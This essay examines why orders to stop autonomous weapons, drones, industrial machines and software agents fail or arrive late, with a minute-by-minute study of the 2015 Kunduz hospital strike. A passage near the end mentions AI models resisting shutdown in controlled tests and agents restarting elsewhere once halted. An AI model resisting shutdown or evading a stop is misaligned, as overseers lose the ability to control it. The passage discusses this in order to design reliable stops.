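Some requests for help can't wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors who help driverless cars merge onto a road. A car that needs help while every supervisor is busy gets none, because the merge will be over before anyone is free. If the same model is applied to drones, one operator supervising twenty would miss 40 per cent of urgent requests, and two operators sharing the same twenty would miss about 12 per cent.

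A second operator also shortens the wait for requests that can be delayed. With twenty-eight drones and two operators sharing one queue, the average wait falls from 280 seconds to about 6. Another option, which needs no second operator, is to put abort calls at the front of the queue. If aborts are rare, each would wait an average of about 19 seconds with twenty-eight drones, while the operator finishes his current decision. This works only if his screen or radio can mark a call as an abort before he answers it.

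In *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling software agents, Besanson (2026) compares the wait for a human with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, he argues, human review is too slow to count as oversight, and the system should treat the action as denied. In his example, the system holds an agent's order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and cancels it if no manager has answered. A drone following the same rule would break off its attack unless the operator confirmed it in time. This is a sensible default when missing an attack does little harm, but a ship's defences can't use it.

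### Stopping before anyone is sure

Whoever receives a warning has to decide how much evidence to wait for. As before, stopping does less harm on average than continuing once the probability that the system is making a mistake exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the harm a wrongful stop causes and H is the harm a correct stop prevents.

H covers only the harm that hasn't happened yet, so it shrinks while a mistaken attack continues. Suppose an autonomous gun will fire on a compound for ten minutes. If the compound is really a hospital, each minute of fire does 10 units of harm. If it is an enemy position, stopping early causes 20 units of harm. At the start, H is 100 and the threshold for stopping is 20/120, or 17 per cent. After five minutes, H is 50 and the threshold is 29 per cent. After eight minutes, H is 20 and the threshold is 50 per cent. The longer an officer waits for proof, the more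 proof he needs to justify stopping the gun and the less harm he can prevent. The crewed American gunship that attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 fired for about half an hour.

Checking can still be worthwhile if it is quick. Suppose the officer puts the chance of a mistake at 30 per cent. Stopping the gun at once has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20, or 14 units. Letting it fire during a check that is certain to give the right answer has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10, or 3 units, per minute. He should therefore wait for the check if it takes less than about four minutes and forty seconds, and otherwise stop the gun immediately. A less reliable check would justify a shorter wait.

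He may also be able to hold fire while someone checks. If a needless pause loses only 2 units, the threshold at the start falls to about 2 per cent. But many more reports will then justify a pause, and each takes up an operator's time. Besanson warns that sending people too many cases makes them less reliable, because they grow tired of alarms.

A single munition is different because all its harm comes at once. H stays the same until the point of no return and then drops to zero. Checking therefore adds no harm as long as the answer comes back in time. In the 60-second example, an operator with a direct line to the soldier has 28 seconds to ask a question, but no time if the message goes through three relays.

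Stopping can do harm even when nobody is under attack. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or bearing a load. In missile defence, C can be far larger than H. Suppose a ship's crew doubts whether an approaching object is a missile or a friendly jet. If a missile hit would kill twenty sailors on average and shooting down the jet would kill two airmen, C is 20, H is 2 and the crew would have to be about 91 per cent sure that the object was friendly before holding fire. A second layer of defence would lower C, since another weapon might still stop the missile.

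### When delay prevents harm

Although delaying an order to stop is harmful, delaying an attack can save lives. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers falsely showed incoming American missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. According to the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, he declined to report a missile strike, though the law would have allowed it, and such a report could have led to a retaliatory launch.

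Petrov's superiors could not order a launch based on a report they never received. Passing a call to attack through another person gives that person a chance to doubt it, but the same step delays an abort when seconds matter. Armed forces therefore have good reason to send orders to stop through fewer people than orders to attack.

Petrov's fortunate decision does not prove that hesitation is always wise. If the missiles had been real, he would have used up time that his government needed. The Lieber Institute also warns that a person who overrides a machine may be wrong and cause worse harm. But a mistaken nuclear launch would do so much harm that even a small doubt justifies waiting. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved a text that would ban using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or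 detonate a nuclear weapon.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. ARI argues that with less time, an operator merely approves whatever the machine recommends.

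The rule would not cover defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives as examples Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells. The five seconds would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical, and commanders could always require longer.

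ARI chose five seconds because it falls between two limits drawn from research on drivers. It says people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of a situation, and learn little more after about seven. It also cites a combat study as evidence that waiting ten seconds has real disadvantages.

The driving research supports the general idea better than it supports the number. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. With longer clips, they got better at counting the cars up to about 7 seconds and at placing them up to about 12, and they were still getting better at judging speeds at 20. The three-second minimum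 comes from a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Those seven generally considered 12 seconds enough.

Lu and colleagues cite another driving study in which few drivers handled a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* tested warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving themselves, so 5 seconds may not be enough to notice what the machine has missed. Judging whether a building is a school is also a different task from placing cars on a plan.

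The combat study does not support an upper limit on how long an operator can wait. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play infantry soldiers in a simulation, with a hand-held display of friendly positions. When the display ran ten seconds behind, they shot at friends significantly more often, even when they knew about the lag. Nobody had to wait before firing, so the experiment shows the danger of old information. An operator with a live picture could wait ten seconds without that problem. The finding is more worrying for relayed reports, since one that has passed through three relays describes where people were a minute ago.

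ARI also cites a British Tornado jet that an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds, and ARI concedes that a five-second minimum might not have saved the aircraft. The proposed exception for intercepting missiles weakens the example further, because the Patriot had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile and the exception would probably have covered that shot.

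Five seconds would give the operator a chance to think, but little chance to consult anyone. If relay times are exponentially distributed with an average of 20 seconds, a relay finishes within five seconds only 22 per cent of the time. An operator with twenty drones is busy with one of them 67 per cent of the time, so the five seconds could easily pass while he attends to another. The wording of any bill would matter more than the number of seconds, because if a law required only the delay, the weapon could fire when the time ran out. ARI wants systems that wait for human approval to be the norm, in which case the weapon would not fire if a request went unanswered.

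In June, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked the congressional committees that write the annual defence bill to require a human decision on every lethal engagement, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This standard is closer to what an operator needs than a fixed amount of time, but it is harder for an inspector to check.

On 17 July, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bipartisan bill that takes a looser approach. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defence would be exempt. The bill would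 also require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for terminating the use of force, which would fill a gap in the existing directive.

Eric Wesley, a retired U.S. Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, warn against reading the bill as requiring approval in the final seconds. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), they describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm a target the machine has already chosen. The operator's click may reassure the public without adding any judgement. They want commanders to set the area, duration, types of target and abort procedures beforehand. Their objection also applies to the five-second proposal, which they don't discuss, because five seconds may be too short for an exhausted person to review anything.

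They also compare a tank gunner with experimental software. The army might pass the gunner as ready for battle after he correctly identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards, while the software scored about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that people are more accurate. But recognising a tank is only part of the decision to attack it, and software may misidentify every example of a kind of building that was not in its training data.

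Wesley and Poynton also want people to remain able to stop an operation, and they want stricter requirements for human review in populated areas. In their example, a weapon searches for armoured vehicles for an hour inside a fixed area. Circumstances could change within that area and hour, as with the ammunition store where families took shelter, and someone would then have to alert the operator before the weapon attacked.

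## What happens in the machine when it is told to stop

Suppose the duty officer gives the order in time, and the operator presses the abort key before the drone reaches the school. His control station registers the key press and transmits the command with proof that it is genuine. The drone's software accepts the command, the control surfaces turn the aircraft away, and the drone reaches a *safe state*, a condition in which the stopped system does no harm of its own. The drone then sends back a confirmation.

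If each of the six steps before the confirmation works 99 times in 100 and the failures are independent, the abort fails about 6 per cent of the time.

### From the key to the confirmation

The first step can fail because the person present has no stop button. The international standard for emergency stops calls for a single human action that overrides every other function, but many automated systems offer only a menu behind a login. Perez imagines a software agent that lets a connected oven overheat while a child is alone in the kitchen. The child has no account, and the system has no mechanical switch. The drone's operator has an account and a key, but he may have selected the wrong drone from the several on his screen.

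Authentication can fail by accepting a false command or by rejecting a genuine one. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet* (2025), which describes a small American attack drone, lists a data link with 256-bit encryption. That encryption should make an abort command very hard to forge, but it also blocks a genuine abort if the crew has loaded the previous day's key into the control station.

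Stop orders used to travel slowly. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line and clip small explosive charges to the rail. When the next train set them off, its driver had to stop. A modern crew can instead clip a wire across both rails, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch as occupied and turn its signals to danger. Radio is quicker than a walking guard, but a hill, a long distance or a jammer can block it, and the sender can't tell when this happens.

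Even when a stop command arrives, the software may not act on it. Designers may lock out an abort in the last moments of a weapon's dive because a late turn could carry the warhead into a neighbouring house. An attacker may also have changed the software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found a program, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

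Regulation can't eliminate the time a machine needs to physically carry out a stop command. Regulators can limit a train's speed or set the gap between trains, but they can't shorten a train's braking distance at a given speed. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but Perez points out that the Act never defines the term. A drone circling over fields is in a safe state only until its battery runs down.

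The last step, confirmation, matters because people act on what they believe has happened. In 2023, as at Holland Park ten years earlier, nobody told passengers at London's Clapham Common station that their alarm had worked, and about 100 of an estimated 500 climbed out of the train. A drone operator who gets no confirmation may press the key again, or tell soldiers to clear a school that is no longer in danger. He also needs to know what the drone is confirming, because if he mistakes "command received" for "turning away", he will stop trying too soon.

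### Cutting the power, or keeping it on

Engineers who build factory machines classify stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes the three categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The last column shows how each category applies to an arm lifting a crate.

| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on the arm |
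|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | The motors go dead in mid-lift, and only a brake can hold the arm up |
| 1 | Removed after a controlled stop | The motors bring the arm to rest and then lose power |
| 2 | Kept on after a controlled stop | The motors bring the arm to rest and go on holding it |

Category 0 is often not the safest way to stop a machine, because it cuts the power. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls it an uncontrolled stop. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load when the current fails, and a heavy saw blade keeps spinning when its motor has no power to brake it. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can resume at once, but a fault in the controller could also set it moving while somebody has a hand inside. *Stop Category*, by the German sensor manufacturer wenglor, therefore rules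 out category 2 for a shutdown in the event of danger and allows the other two.

The standard covers machinery, not aircraft, but its categories can be applied by analogy. Cutting the invented drone's motor resembles category 0, landing it in a field and then switching it off resembles category 1, and making it circle resembles category 2. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so even circling requires the motor, navigation and battery to keep working.

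Removing power from a machine can cause great harm, as it did with a freight train in 2013. An engineer had parked the train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with 7.7 million litres of crude oil aboard. He left one locomotive running to supply air to the brakes; the hand brakes he had set were too few to hold the train alone. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters put out the fire, shut off the fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The compressor then stopped, and air leaked from the brakes until they could no longer hold the train, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. The derailment and fire killed 47 people.

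The firefighters had discussed the train's condition with a rail traffic controller before leaving, and a track foreman was with them, though he had no background in operating locomotives. Nobody started another locomotive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2014) also found that a safety control on the lead locomotive was not wired to apply the brakes when someone opened those breakers. The train was not autonomous and no software had misjudged anything, but an autonomous machine can have the same flaw if whatever keeps it harmless depends on the supply that a responder cuts.

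Chemical plants commonly use automatic shutdown systems that need power to keep the process running, so a loss of power or signal moves the valves towards the safe position. Designers can do this only where a safe position exists, and there may not be one for a robot holding a patient or an aircraft in flight.

### A pause that people are willing to use

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop from an *intervention*, which changes an automated process for a limited time and then lets it resume. He argues that because an emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, people tend to avoid it and let the process run, or find an unofficial way around it.

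Herrmann's main example is automatic braking in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the system may brake although the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch the system off at such places and occasionally forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of a serious collision later. He proposes a button that suspends the braking system for a preset time. The system would then resume and signal that it had done so. Likewise, a driver who sees small children near a self-parking car could pause the car until they have passed.

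Herrmann argues from examples and earlier literature and does not measure how often people hold back. Evidence from aviation suggests that the losses from stopping are only part of the explanation. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and they can usually circle and try again. Yet they abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez. Being able to try again easily removes one reason for continuing, but leaves habit and confidence as others.

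An operator needs less doubt to justify a stop when stopping loses less. Suppose a mistaken attack would do 90 units of harm. If breaking off wastes the munition and lets the target escape, a loss of 10 units, the operator should abort once he thinks the chance of a mistake exceeds 10 per cent. If the munition can circle and attack again, the loss is only 1 unit, and a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough.

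If Herrmann's scheme is applied to weapons, a pause in an attack should last until someone gives a new order. He wants the automatic system to take over again when the time is up, which makes sense for brakes because the truck is safer with them on. But a drone that paused for a minute and then resumed its dive at the school would only delay the harm.

### Calling off a weapon in flight

*Loitering munitions* are drones that circle over an area until they find or receive a target, then dive into it and explode. Breaking off the dive is called a *wave-off*. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined 24 models and found that makers advertise most of them with a two-way data link, human approval of each strike and the ability to abort. Their evidence comes from brochures, press reports and other public material. Watts and Bode (2023) caution in the accompanying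 *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that they have neither used the weapons nor watched them in tests.

Manufacturers are usually vague about the last moment at which an operator can abort an attack. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) reports that operators of the Switchblade 600 can abort "at any time" if they see non-combatants near the target. Israel Aerospace Industries promises "cessation of attack at any stage" for its Mini Harpy, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. Neither claim can hold for the final instant, because an aircraft needs some height and time to pull out of a dive.

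StrategyPage's *Suicide Attacks No Longer Mandatory* (2017) reports that the operator of another Israeli munition, the SkyStriker, can abort as late as two seconds before impact. At its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the SkyStriker covers about 100 metres in that time. An operator who takes a second and a half to recognise a child and press the key must therefore see her at least three and a half seconds before impact, even with no delay on the radio link. If the SkyStriker finds no target, it can fly back and land with a parachute and an airbag, so the army need not lose the drone when it gives up an attack.

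The operator of a Hero loitering munition can break off an attack, return the munition to circling, and then assign a different target or attack the first one later when conditions are better, according to *About Loitering Munitions*, a page by the manufacturer, UVision. The operator of an Israeli Harop has up to nine hours of flight in which to do this, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). Such a long flight gives the operator time to check, but an approval given early on may be out of date by the time the munition strikes.

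Some munitions can abort without an operator. The Taiwanese Chien Hsiang homes in on enemy radar, and media reports in Watts and Bode's catalogue describe it breaking off and circling again if the radar goes silent. This mechanism responds only to the loss of the signal, so it wouldn't stop the attack if an ambulance parked beside a radar that stayed on. Programmers can also set the Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's radar-hunting drone, to ditch in a chosen area or attack a secondary target if it can't find its assigned one.

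Limits on area and time take effect without a message. The original Harpy searches a designated area for radar signals on chosen frequencies and can fly for up to nine hours. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts such weapons with homing missiles, which have only a short flight to find a target. A missile's fuel thus sets a strict time limit, but a commander using a loitering munition has to choose one. Bode and Watts urge states to control both the duration and the area. Jamming satellite navigation, however, might prevent a drone from detecting that it has crossed the boundary.

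Some weapons are designed to destroy themselves if they find no target. The American CBU-105 bomb scatters forty small warheads, called Skeets, that use sensors to detect vehicles. A Skeet that detects none should blow itself up, and a backup should make it inert if that fails. The aircrew cannot stop the attack once they have released the bomb. Self-destruction can also fail and leave a hazard for people nearby. Human Rights Watch has documented Skeets in Yemen that failed to explode.

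Rocket ranges use *flight termination*, the deliberate destruction or disabling of a vehicle that leaves its safe path. In April 2023, SpaceX's uncrewed Starship rocket lost control on its first full test flight. Its automatic termination system fired its charges as intended, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight. Termination also relies on officials keeping people out of the area underneath. If a weapon were destroyed over a town, the falling wreckage and live warhead could be as bad as the original error.

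### What a drone does when the link goes dead

If the radio link fails, the operator has no options left. The drone then follows its *lost-link behaviour*, which someone has to choose before take-off. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for small drones, offers most of the possible behaviours in a single settings menu. None of them is safe everywhere, especially for a drone with a warhead.

| Setting | What the drone does | What can go wrong if it is armed |
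|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point or another set place | It brings a live warhead to its own crew and may show the enemy where they are |
| Hold | Hovers or circles | The battery runs out before the link comes back |
| Land | Comes down where it is | It lands among civilians or enemy troops |
| Terminate | Shuts off its controls, and may release a parachute | It falls on whatever is below |
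| No action | Continues a programmed mission | Nobody can call it back |

The chosen behaviour may also fail to start. In August 2010 the U.S. Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter should have flown back by itself, but a software fault prevented this, and it flew on towards Washington and entered restricted airspace. Its operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

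### The jamming conflict

A railway can safely treat the absence of a signal as an order to stop. On the Metropolitan Railway, if an explosive charge went off and no signal followed, drivers had to act as if they had been given a danger signal. The rule worked because nobody stood to gain from silencing the signals, but an army's enemy gains a great deal from cutting the link to a weapon. If the weapon breaks off whenever the link fails, the enemy can always stop it by jamming, and if it carries on, nobody can recall it.

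Like Besanson, Burak Oktenli argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an autonomous system should cancel an irreversible action if approval doesn't arrive within a fixed time. He wants a mechanism outside the AI model to enforce this, because an enemy who can shape the model's inputs may be able to make it override its own restraints. He also wants the rule to depend on the stakes. A drone could move or gather sensor data by itself, but a munition near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. He rejects the objection that this slows the force down, arguing that commanders won't deploy a weapon whose actions they can't limit. He doesn't explain how the munition would receive approval under heavy jamming.

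The weapons that Just Security describes differ in how much of an attack they can carry out without a link to the operator. Russia's V2U can reportedly select a target after losing contact, so jamming it removes any chance of recall without protecting the target. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a person chose the target and gave up control only for the final dive. If the link then failed, the munition could continue pursuing that target, so its maker's promise of an abort at any time holds only while the link works. Anduril's Altius is more cautious. If its chief executive's 2023 account still applies, an operator must approve each engagement, so jamming the link before approval should prevent the attack.

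As a rough illustration, suppose an enemy jams the link to the drones in 60 of every 100 approved attacks, and 2 per cent of approved attacks are mistakes that an operator with a working link would have caught. If the drones break off when they lose contact, the force gives up about 59 good attacks to prevent about one mistaken one. Breaking off does less harm than continuing only if a mistaken attack is more than 49 times as bad as the loss of a good one. Many people would accept that ratio if the mistake meant hitting a school, but few would if it meant hitting an empty truck on a deserted road.

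The calculation leaves out the enemy's response. Once the enemy learns that jammed drones turn back, it will jam all 100, and the army will be under pressure to change the setting. This is probably why a rule that makes every weapon break off is hard to sustain in a long war, even if it is sensible for a single flight. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. The cable adds weight, reduces range, and can snag or break.

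The Switchblade's arrangement is a reasonable compromise when a person has just identified a tank in open country and the dive lasts a few seconds. It is much weaker when minutes pass between choosing the target and hitting it, or when people can walk into the target area. The invented drone had the wrong building in view from the start, so continuing without a link would only have completed the mistake.

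### Stopping one part and leaving the rest

Aborting one drone's mission may not stop the attack if the drone is part of a swarm. Drones in a swarm may divide targets among themselves, using software that reassigns the work of any member that drops out, which is useful when the enemy shoots one down. But if the operator diverts one drone from a school and the others detect only that a member is missing, another may take over its target. The stop command has to cancel the task throughout the swarm as well as divert the drone.

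A stop command sent to a group of drones has to reach every one of them. If each of twenty drones has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the command, the chance that all twenty receive it is only 36 per cent. Sending it three times raises that to more than 99 per cent if the losses are independent, but a hill or a jammer that blocks the first message will usually block the other two. An operator who has confirmations from nineteen drones still knows very little about the twentieth.

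Stopping is harder to define for a software agent because its parts may belong to different companies. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, and halting it at any one of them leaves something running.

- Stopping the AI model from producing more output doesn't cancel instructions it has already issued.
- If the company using the agent cuts its access to one tool, the agent's program may try another.
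- If someone shuts down the server that runs the program, the program can start again elsewhere.
- If the model's provider stops answering requests, the program keeps running with its earlier tasks under way.
- Withholding the processors stops the computing that depends on them, but existing export controls govern who may buy chips, not whether a chip may keep running.
- Cutting the electricity stops the local machines and may destroy the records that show what the agent did.

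None of these undoes a payment already made or a message already sent. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents' shared message channel was a seventh place to intervene. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies, and none of those in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

Often the most useful way to stop an agent is to revoke its permissions. When a model writes "send this email", it only produces text, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. Revoking that program's password or digital key stops the email, whatever the model writes next. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so a reliable stop can't depend on the model's cooperation.

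The order of the steps matters too, as it does when shutting down a chemical plant. Someone who cuts the power first may lose the list of scheduled jobs and never learn which are waiting on another company's server. It would usually be better to revoke the agent's permissions, cancel the jobs it has already handed out, save the records and then shut down the program. Two American proposals, California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to shut their models down. According to Perez, neither specifies an order for the steps.

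## How a stop order is lost between headquarters and the unit

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz. The AC-130U is a crewed aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from its side. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital and had sent its coordinates to American and NATO commanders four days earlier. MSF reached a military headquarters by phone eleven minutes after the first shell, but the gunship kept firing for another eighteen minutes.

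People chose the target and fired the guns in this airstrike, but the case bears on autonomous weapons because investigators recorded, almost minute by minute, who knew what during the attack. The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015), which draws on the aircraft's recordings and more than 65 interviews. The military blacked out many names and times before publishing it, so the sequence of events has some gaps.

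### How the crew came to aim at a hospital

The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September, and a small American special forces team had been fighting there for days with little sleep. On the night of the strike, an Afghan unit planned to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound that it believed the Taliban held. The American ground commander agreed to give the unit air support. He spoke to the gunship through a controller on his first deployment in that job, and neither man could see the compound.

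The crew took off without knowing that there was a hospital nearby. An urgent call for help had brought their departure forward by 69 minutes, so they missed their briefing and left without charts of protected sites. At 18:47 the air headquarters emailed them a file that marked the hospital, but it never reached their computer. At 21:09 the aircraft's data link failed, which ended email and video for the night. According to Garamone (2016), in *Centcom Commander*, General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings in 2016, blamed a failed satellite radio for keeping the information from the crew. The investigators placed more blame on the staff, because the air headquarters neither checked that the file had arrived nor tried to pass on the information by voice radio, which still worked and which the crew used to send five situation reports.

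Since October 2014, the hospital had been on the military's *no-strike list*, a database of places that forces may not attack. At least 35 people in various headquarters had received the hospital's coordinates by email before the strike.

Over Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them, and they moved to an orbit about eight miles out. From there, the coordinates of the intelligence compound led their camera to an empty field. They looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. The navigator asked whether this was the right place, and fifteen seconds later the controller said it was. Neither he nor the Afghan officers he was relying on could see what the crew was looking at.

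When the gunship returned to a closer orbit, the operator of its television camera tried the coordinates again, and this time they led to the intelligence compound. He told the rest of the crew and asked them to be sure of the building before anyone declared the people there hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot said nothing. Nobody told the controller that the coordinates now pointed to a different building. Instead, the navigator asked him to describe the compound, and the controller relayed that it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, so the crew concluded that it was the target.

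Sisk, in *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'*, describes a crew that circled for more than an hour in disbelief, but the recordings support him only in part. The camera operator complained that the controller was "being very vague", and the navigator wasn't sure what "softening" the target meant. When he asked, the controller replied that the commander wanted to "destroy targets of all opportunity that may impede partner forces' success". But these later doubts were mostly about what the crew had permission to shoot. They had become confident about the building, and one of them wrote afterwards that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the right compound.

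Two checks might still have caught the mistake. The first was that General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, had to approve any strike to clear the way for an attack. The ground commander cited self-defence, which he could invoke without asking, so no request went to Campbell. The second check was to compare the building's coordinates with the no-strike list, but from 1:00 until 2:07 only the crew watching the building knew them. One minute before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates to the air headquarters, using the wrong radio procedure. The officer at the other end didn't acknowledge the message, read the coordinates back or plot them.

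### Thirty minutes

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:07 | The crew radios the coordinates of its target, and nobody acknowledges them |
| 2:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 2:19 | MSF's country representative phones the special operations headquarters |
| 2:25 or 2:33 | The headquarters realises that the gunship is hitting the hospital |
| 2:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital |
| 2:38 | The order to cease fire reaches the crew |
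| 3:03 | A United Nations representative phones the NATO headquarters |

MSF's representative reached an officer of the special operations task force at Bagram, a large American base. The officer told the battle captain, who runs the operations room, that an air strike was hitting the hospital, but he couldn't say whose it was. With fighting all around Kunduz, nobody knew at first who was firing, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

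The task force was badly placed to recognise that the target was a hospital. Its staff didn't know that the Afghan unit was heading for the intelligence compound and thought the objective was a prison in the south of the city. Their Predator surveillance drone was watching the prison, and they turned its camera to the hospital only towards the end of the strike. They were also supporting another operation elsewhere and a helicopter flight bringing supplies into Kunduz. The investigators were reasonably certain that staff at any headquarters could have recognised the hospital if they had seen what the crew saw.

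The task force's own air controller then radioed the gunship and asked for the coordinates of its target, which the crew gave him. Two minutes later he asked whether their fire was affecting a large compound to the south. According to the transcript, the headquarters identified this compound as the Kunduz Trauma Center and asked the crew to verify that they had hit only armed people to the north of it. The crew answered that all their fire was landing in and around "the T-shaped building", which was the hospital. Each side apparently thought the target and the hospital were separate places and interpreted the other's words accordingly. The crew then reported large secondary explosions, and the headquarters acknowledged the report.

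The task force never called "check fire" or "cease fire". By the investigators' count, the gunship kept shooting for eight minutes after this enquiry.

The officer who had taken the first call rang MSF back to confirm the location. At 2:33 he returned to the operations room and said, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." (Elsewhere the same report puts the realisation at 2:25.) Headquarters had been talking directly to the crew only minutes before, but the task force now contacted the ground commander and asked him to call in over a different channel. After hearing the news, the commander told his controller, who told the crew to cease fire.

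Other warnings went to people even further from the gunship crew. The UN representative reached the director of NATO's operations centre by phone at 3:03, 25 minutes after the strike had ended. The air headquarters, which had sent the gunship, heard of possible civilian casualties at 4:25. An officer there reviewed the recording with his lawyer and concluded that the crew had followed procedure. When MSF staff in Kabul texted the task force that one colleague was dead and many were missing, an officer replied that he was sorry and still didn't know what had happened.

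Noticing and reporting the attack took 11 minutes, from the first shell to the phone call. Judging the report and relaying it took another 19, and the crew needed hardly any time to obey. The stop order therefore took about 30 minutes to take effect. The last shell was fired 29 minutes after the first, so the order came about a minute too late to prevent even that one. It would have had to come much sooner to save most of the people in the building.

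Most of the avoidable delay was in the 19 minutes. If the officer who took the call had asked at once for a pause, and the task force's controller had passed it to the crew by 2:21, it would have prevented more than a hundred of the gunship's 211 rounds, based on its average rate of about seven a minute. The headquarters could have told every aircraft over the city to hold fire while it checked which one was responsible.

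A general pause could endanger soldiers who are relying on the aircraft to stay alive. General Campbell (2015) says in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that the headquarters believed the troops needed immediate protection. In fact, no American or Afghan unit in the operation was in contact with the enemy when the ground commander authorised the strike, and the Afghan convoy that he thought was under fire was about nine kilometres from its objective. A pause would have done little harm, but the people who could have ordered one didn't know that.

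The strike would have been easiest to stop during the 68 minutes the crew spent watching the hospital before firing. They had recently refuelled and faced no deadline, and reading the coordinates to someone with the no-strike list in front of him would have taken perhaps a minute.

### Whether anyone stopped the gunship

The two accounts differ on whether an order ended the strike. In November 2015 Campbell said that commanders did not realise the mistake until 2:37, and that by then the aircraft "had already ceased firing". According to the summary that U.S. Central Command issued in 2016, messages passed through several levels of command before the ground commander understood and halted the strike at about 2:38.

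The full investigation explains most of the difference. It puts the last round fired at the hospital at 2:37 and the cease-fire call at 2:38, although another passage has the firing continue until 2:38. One shell was still in an overheated gun. Someone whose name the military redacted had authorised the crew to fire it into the compound but then called "cease fire", and the crew fired it into an open field instead. So the bombardment was probably over by the time of the call, as Campbell said, but the call probably kept one more shell from being fired at the hospital.

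He seems to judge the headquarters too leniently on the more important point. The investigators wrote that several levels of command knew before the final round landed that the gunship was hitting the wrong compound. People in the chain of command knew this for at least four minutes, and perhaps twelve, but the information did not reach the crew.

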